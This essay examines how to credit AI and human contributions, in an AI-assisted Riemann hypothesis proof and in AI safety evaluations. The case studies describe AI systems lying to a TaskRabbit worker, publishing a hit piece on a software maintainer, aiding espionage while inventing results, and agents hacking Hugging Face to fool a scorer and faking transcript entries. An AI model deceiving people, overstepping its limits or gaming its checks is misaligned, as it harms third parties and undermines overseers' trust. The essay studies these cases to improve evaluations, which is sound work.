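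Buckmaster was also frank about AI's part in his own work. He credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him horrendous to read. "Humans or AI?" is a poor question about either side's results, since both involved human ideas and choices as well as long machine-written arguments.

### Credit for each part

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose describing the stages of such work separately. They wrote about information theory, but their scales also fit other mathematics. The last column applies them to the Riemann proof as Alpöge first released it.

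| Stage | Levels | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Human; refined by AI; originated by AI | Human |
| Finding the solution | Direct prompting; interactive collaboration; automated search | Interactive collaboration |
| Checking the reasoning | Unchecked; by the authors; by an outside expert; formal | Formal |
| Explaining it | Mainly AI; AI text that authors revised; mainly human | No full written proof |

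Numerical calculations have a separate scale. Keeping the stages separate prevents success at one from being counted as success at another. If AI supplied a key lemma, the lemma is still AI-assisted, however carefully the authors checked it.

The label "interactive collaboration" would cover both the weeks when Alpöge was leading and the end, when he could barely keep up. Tian and Narayanan therefore recommend describing the main components, such as a lemma, a construction or a counterexample, individually where possible. For the Riemann proof, authors could credit Alpöge with the move out of the toy setting and Claude with the √X chain. They could list the first use of theta lifts as unknown until someone checks. Tian and Narayanan similarly put an asterisk beside any classification they had to infer in their own survey.

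They reject percentages because measuring each contributor's share by time, text or originality could give very different numbers. A short lemma may matter more than a hundred routine pages. Asking what would have happened without each contributor doesn't produce shares either. If a proof would have failed without the human and also without the machine, each counts as responsible for all of it, for a total of 200%.

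The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, and someone may have to decide who gets it. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that, according to the institute's president, Martin Bridson, the rules date from before AI and the institute hasn't decided what to do. A list of who contributed which lemma would help, but the institute would still have to judge whether choosing an approach is worth as much as making it work.

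### Who gains by hiding help

A mathematician looking for a job may want to hide an AI's help. Suppose a hiring committee gives an AI-assisted theorem half the credit of an unassisted one, and gives no credit to an applicant it catches concealing the help. Concealment then earns more credit on average than disclosure whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%. If the committee gives assisted work 90% of the credit, concealment earns more only when that chance is below 10%. Without a record of how the work was done, the chance of getting caught is probably small. Devaluing assisted work therefore puts applicants who disclose the help at a disadvantage to those who conceal it.

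It may still be fair to give an AI-assisted theorem somewhat less weight. If a committee wants someone who can find proofs without a machine, such a theorem is weaker evidence of that ability. The committee could test the ability directly, by asking applicants to work at a blackboard, instead of relying on what they choose to disclose.

Some authors already advertise that humans wrote their papers. Fallon and Iverson (2026) say in a footnote to *Conference signals* that humans wrote it for humans, and they devote a section to how they did and did not use AI. This is good disclosure, but if "written by humans" becomes a mark of quality, less scrupulous authors will want to use it too.

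AI companies sell models, so they gain when people believe that a model needed no help, and they may want to hide human help. A rule that only requires authors to disclose their use of AI would not reveal that help. Companies should also disclose in their announcements who chose the problem, how many people worked on it and what they told the model.

One way to weaken the mathematicians' motive is to attach less prestige to finding a proof first. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians should put more emphasis on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results. But AI can do much of that work too. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and disclosed their use. If universities start hiring people for their explanations, applicants will have a reason to hide AI's part in writing them.

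### Authors' accounts and transcripts

Authors' own accounts are still the main evidence of who did what in these cases, and even cooperative people leave things out. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, had seven people translate proofs into Lean, sometimes with AI tools, and recorded videos of their work. When a questionnaire later asked which tools they had used, some participants left some out. They had no obvious reason to hide anything, and the work was recent and had taken hours rather than months.

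Alpöge's account has similar weaknesses. Claude compiled the timeline, so one of the two contributors helped write the history of their collaboration. Alpöge warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense. He also joked about the length of the written proof, which is much easier to check. The announcement put it at more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated the figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages.

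Full transcripts would show the order in which ideas appeared, who first raised each one, and which ones were dead ends. If Claude proposed forty approaches and Alpöge rejected thirty-nine, his judgment contributed a great deal, even though every idea was Claude's. Published selections can't show this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the eleven-day run that produced its computer-checked proof and useful verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic chose the excerpts.

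A complete transcript would not include a conversation with a colleague or an idea from a paper the mathematician had just read. Buckmaster and Alpöge used several models, so a record from one of them could make an idea look like a person's own when it had come from another model. Companies may also refuse to publish transcripts that reveal how an unreleased model works, and outsiders would have to trust that nobody had edited the published ones, as with Deep Blue's logs. Giving an independent mathematician a dated copy during the work would reduce both problems.

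For the Riemann proof, that mathematician could begin by searching for the words "theta lift" and seeing whether Alpöge or Claude used them first.

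## How evaluators can separate capability and intent from human direction

A search of the Riemann transcripts couldn't show whether Claude would have found theta lifts without Alpöge. For any surprising behavior, an evaluator needs to ask whether the system did it, whether it could do it again unaided, and whether it was aiming at that result.

These questions need different evidence. An evaluator can answer the first from records of a single event, but can answer the second only by running repeated trials. Answering the third usually takes trials in which the evaluator changes what the system has to gain. People often answer one question and think they have answered another. For example, a program may have written every word of a lie but needed a person's help to reach the point of telling it.

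### The TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023 OpenAI released its model GPT-4, along with a document describing safety tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. During one test GPT-4 tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

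The story spread quickly. In Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, Cox quoted OpenAI's description, which starts when the model messages the worker and leaves out much of what people had already done.

The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces most of the run and marks who wrote each part. The researchers' opening prompt told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a fake name and a debit card loaded with $250. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions by typing and clicking, and was "fairly forgiving" when they were unclear.

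GPT-4 wrote the job description and chose a worker, who opened the account. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 decided to delegate it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this reasoning with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then went back to the worker for help.

The worker solved one puzzle, and the site presented a second. At that point he asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then lied. He sent the second answer, and GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip. But the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

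GPT-4 wrote the lie itself, but the run doesn't show that it could get past a CAPTCHA by hiring someone, because it needed a hint to continue and still failed. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a later retelling that nevertheless says the model "was able to hire a human" to solve the tests, and asks how a program that couldn't pass a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anyone. The payment came from ARC's debit card. A follow-up post, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, goes through ARC's six-page record in detail.

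The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already compared the story with an earlier account by ARC, and argued that GPT-4 had acted with much less independence than the headlines suggested. The full record supports her about the hiring, which Vice's headline wrongly credited to the model. Futurism made the opposite mistake when it reported that the researchers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot and to make up an excuse. Those words came from GPT-4's own reasoning.

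It is harder to say what the lie reveals about intent. The researchers had chosen the goal, and GPT-4 chose to lie to achieve it. But they had given it a fake name, which may have suggested that it should pose as a person. A fair test would repeat the conversation many times, with and without the name, and compare how often GPT-4 lied.

ARC explained that it had helped the model past seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities slightly beyond its reach. This is a sensible way to look for future risks, but the result shows what the model can do with human help. The team later changed its method. In the tests that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, people stepped in only when a model refused a task, not when it got stuck.

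### The attack on a software maintainer

Nobody was keeping such a record for the public in February 2026, when an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him.

Shambaugh first tried to establish whether an agent was involved. He reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

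Activity that continues without a break for sleep is good evidence against a person doing everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence that nobody asked for the attack, because an operator can type an instruction in ten seconds and leave the agent running. Suppose the initial probabilities were 60% that the agent acted alone, 20% that its operator directed it and 20% that a person was impersonating an agent. If the activity pattern is ten times as likely with a real agent as with a human impersonator, the probabilities become about 73%, 24% and 2%. Impersonation now looks very unlikely, but the agent is still only three times as likely to have acted alone as to have been directed.

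The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the operator's statement in another post, reprinted in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work, and manage almost everything itself. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

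The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but the denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not", but the error matters because this is the only direct testimony about the instructions.

| Question | What the operator says | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was an agent running the account? | Yes | 59 hours of regular activity; long posts in quick succession |
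| Did the operator leave replies to the agent? | Yes | The agent's own account of its guidance |
| Did the operator order or approve the attack? | No | The agent said corrective guidance came only afterwards |
| Who wrote the combative lines in its personality file? | Unsure about some of them | Some lines have human-looking mistakes, while others read like AI |

The agent's statements add little independent support, because the operator controlled the agent and its accounts. The personality file is more informative. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. The operator and the agent each published a version of the file, and the two matched except that the agent's lacked the last few lines. However, one person could have supplied both.

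If the file is genuine, it helps explain how the attack could have happened without a specific order. But the agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. If the operator wrote them, a person had made the agent combative before it encountered Shambaugh. If the agent added them, its behavior had drifted while the operator paid little attention.

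Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates seem reasonable, though they are one man's judgment and he was the target. The agent's apology and the lack of further attacks are evidence against a deliberate troll. But the operator let the agent run for six days after the attack and never explained why.

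The messages between operator and agent in the first eight hours would largely settle the matter. Because the operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything, an investigator would need records from each.

Evaluators could also give the same personality file to new agents, reject their code and see how often they retaliate. A high rate would show that the file makes attacks likely, but the operator may not have ordered this attack even if the rate is low. If one agent in 1,000 retaliates, 100 trials will probably produce no attacks, but 10,000 agents with rejected code will produce about ten, and the public hears about those.

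Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little to most people, because cheap, personalized harassment is dangerous whether or not someone ordered it. He is right about the harm and the capability, since the agent could evidently research a person and publish an attack. The explanation matters more for prevention. Tracing operators would deter people who order attacks, but it may not deter those who never expected one.

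### What Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent measures

With the matplotlib agent, the public could see the actions but not the instructions. When Anthropic found that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored was using Claude to break into computer systems, it could read what the group had typed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organizations, succeeded against a handful, and had AI carry out 80% to 90% of "tactical operations" independently.

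Anthropic based this estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, far too many for a person to type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, which suggested it was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

The speed is convincing evidence that people weren't choosing each step as it happened. It doesn't show that Claude chose every step, because the attackers had built a framework around it that divided up the work and controlled when each phase began. Some of the apparent autonomy was therefore human work done in advance.

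People also made the main decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%, but they could have stopped the attack by withholding approval. Tian and Narayanan's objection to percentages in mathematics applies here, because a person's share of the work doesn't measure how much control they had.

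The percentage also leaves out whatever the attackers did without Claude. Anthropic says it could see only their use of Claude. Suppose Claude carried out 850 of the 1,000 operations that Anthropic saw, or 85%. If people carried out another 700 with other tools, Claude's share of the whole campaign would be 50%.

Outside experts wanted evidence they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces other organizations use to find out whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. He told CyberScoop that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Toby Murray, a computer scientist, made the same complaint in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, and found the claims unsurprising given how much Claude already helped programmers. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*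 quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, who doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes both alarm and skepticism.

These objections concern different questions. Indicators of compromise would help confirm that the break-ins happened, but they wouldn't show whether a person or Claude had chosen a particular step. An outsider would need the prompts and the framework's code to determine that. Tentler's doubt was about capability, and it looks much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, with nobody directing them. But evaluators can't use that attack to verify Anthropic's figure for 2025.

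Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anyone who counted successes from Claude's own summaries would have overestimated its abilities.

The campaign is poor evidence that Claude was aiming at espionage, because the attackers planned the spying on these organizations. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's compliance shows that people could deceive it into doing harmful work.

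### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no human attackers were responsible. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know the attack was happening. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each exercise.

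OpenAI invited two staff members of METR (formerly ARC's evaluation team) and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

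The first explanation for the Hugging Face incident was that the AIs wanted to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated this explanation in July, citing OpenAI. In August, METR concluded that most of the AIs had mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked.

The best evidence for this is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test would accept. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way, and many of the agents were confident that theirs was one of these. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting an answer improperly, so they wanted to know how to fool it. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a web version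 of the same report, says that learning to trick the scorer seems to have mattered more to them than finding legitimate solutions.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked transcripts. OpenAI's version didn't, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this might have found the attack senseless or assumed it had a more sinister purpose. The agents' aim makes sense only given what they believed.

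METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It used AI analysts to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in finding solutions or other agents' records in 89. When they had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

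That lead is smaller than it looks, because if the analysts had misclassified 15 agents in the scorer's favor, the true result would be a tie at 45 each. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. The agents' situation is better evidence for METR's conclusion than the count is.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with leaked answers showed. But in this case, many agents wrote plainly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, though it could not rule out having missed some. The agents did try to deceive the automated scorer, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained entries they had faked, which all appeared to be small tests.

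No human told the agents to attack, but other agents did. Of the 100 agents in the group, 25 joined partly because another agent had assigned them work, and 21 joined partly to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The attack was unaided in the sense that people made no choices during it, but people had trained the agents, set them impossible exercises and let some run for days.

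METR thought the group had reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Evaluators who tested one agent for an hour could have gotten a reassuring result without learning much about the capability of hundreds of agents sharing their work over several days.

OpenAI limited METR to seven questions and to events up to July 13, although its agents compromised more of its systems after that date. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators had affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

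Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argue that an investigation on these terms wasn't truly independent. Another reader replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. METR took no payment and published many of its own reasons for doubt. But it couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, or demand records as a court can.

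### What failures and successes show

Psychologists faced similar problems long before language models. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) borrows a distinction from the study of language and the mind. Performance is what a person or machine does on a particular occasion, and competence is the underlying ability. Someone who can't read a sign that flashes by too quickly may still be able to read. Firestone advises researchers to compare people and machines fairly by giving them similar constraints or adapting the task to each.

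Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of two mistakes that anthropocentric bias can cause in evaluating language models. One is to overlook an incidental obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability. For example, a model may answer poorly when asked whether sentences are grammatical, but consistently assign higher probabilities to the grammatical ones. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because the model doesn't use it the way a person would. They recommend studying models' internal workings as well as their behavior.

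In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that could answer arithmetic problems by watching people's heads, without doing any arithmetic.

These pieces of advice conflict over GPT-4's failed login. By Firestone's distinction, GPT-4 may have been more capable than its performance showed, because the CAPTCHA expired while a researcher relayed messages by hand. A better browser might have prevented that. But evaluators following Morgan's rule should not credit GPT-4 with a plan that a researcher partly supplied.

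Both can be right, because the researchers gave two kinds of help. They clicked buttons for GPT-4, which removed an obstacle that had little to do with planning, and they told it to go back to the worker, which did some of the planning for it. In a test of planning, an evaluator can fairly give the first kind of help if the report mentions it, but not the second, because it supplies the ability being tested. Clicking would be unfair for the same reason in a test of whether a model can use a website.

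Morgan's rule and Millière and Rathkopf's advice lead to different explanations of what the Hugging Face agents did. Someone applying Morgan's rule might say that the agents had no aims and were only imitating stories about hackers. That explanation has to predict their behavior, such as risking their own scores to learn about the scorer. If attributing aims to the agents predicts this better, a preference for simple mechanisms isn't a good enough reason to reject it. Morgan later added that his rule allows explaining behavior by a higher faculty when there is independent evidence for that faculty.

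His rule also gives little guidance on whether a hidden person is involved, because it ranks explanations of what happens inside one animal. Investigators using it would have favored calculation over a secret grandmaster in Deep Blue's case, but they might also have chosen clockwork over a chess player as the explanation for the Turk, which did have a player inside. To decide whether somebody else is involved, an investigator needs base rates and records.

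### Records, reruns and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to record every human intervention as it happens. ARC's colored text let people see months later that a person had written one crucial line of GPT-4's reasoning. A record should include the starting prompt, any accounts or money supplied, every hint and every retry. This takes staff time, and companies may not want to reveal their prompts. The faked entries in the Hugging Face transcripts show that evaluators should also keep the record where the agents can't change it, which takes engineering work.

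A log can't show what a system would have done without human help, so evaluators need to run the task again without that help. Removing it can have a large effect, as it did when Jones and Bergen ran their Turing test on GPT-4.5 without a persona prompt. Smaller effects take many trials to detect. If a model succeeds 60% of the time with hints and 40% without, an evaluator needs about 97 runs with hints and 97 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At $100 a run, testing one task would cost about $19,000.

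Removing all help can also make a model look weaker than it is, because it may fail over a problem that a user would fix in seconds. Reporting results with and without help avoids choosing between these errors, but it doubles the work.

Evaluators should report every attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best results makes a model look more capable than it is, as happened with GPT-3 in the Guardian. A model can also look dangerous if researchers run 1,000 conversations and publish only the one containing a threat. Full reporting costs little money, but it exposes embarrassing failures, and evaluators must define an attempt before testing starts so that a company can't dismiss its failures as debugging.

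When outsiders set the tasks, as in the second round of the First Proof test, a company can't choose ones its model does well. But outsiders make mistakes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that one well-known test of AI agents counted empty responses as successes. Applying the paper's checklist to a test of hacking ability reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. Evaluators can do a simple check for such errors by running a program that does nothing and seeing whether it scores above zero.

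ExploitGym's impossible exercises gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, and its published paper gave them ideas about how the scorer worked. Evaluators can keep tasks secret and have experts attempt each one first, but this is slow, and other researchers can't check a secret test.

Claims about intent need especially careful controls. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They warn that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. A striking line from a model's reasoning is only an anecdote until evaluators count how often similar lines appear and check whether they still appear when the model has nothing to gain.

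Independent investigations take a lot of time and computing. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, to review the transcripts. It found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent under review.

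A commenter on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another company's model. That would have been a useful check, though two models can share a bias. Investigators should also read randomly chosen passages themselves, because an AI analyst that picks the passages can accidentally hide its own mistakes.

The most useful step would be to rerun OpenAI's unreleased model under controlled conditions. IBM made this impossible for Deep Blue by dismantling the machine. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted its model and restricted researchers' access, so it may still be able to allow a rerun. To do so, OpenAI would have to reactivate a model that took part in a serious attack and pay for much stronger isolation than it had in July.

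An outside team could then give the agents impossible exercises in a sealed copy of the test. The team could show some agents exactly how the scorer works, give others the records of earlier attempts, and give the rest neither. If METR is right about the motive, the agents that were shown how the scorer works should be the least likely to try to break into anything.
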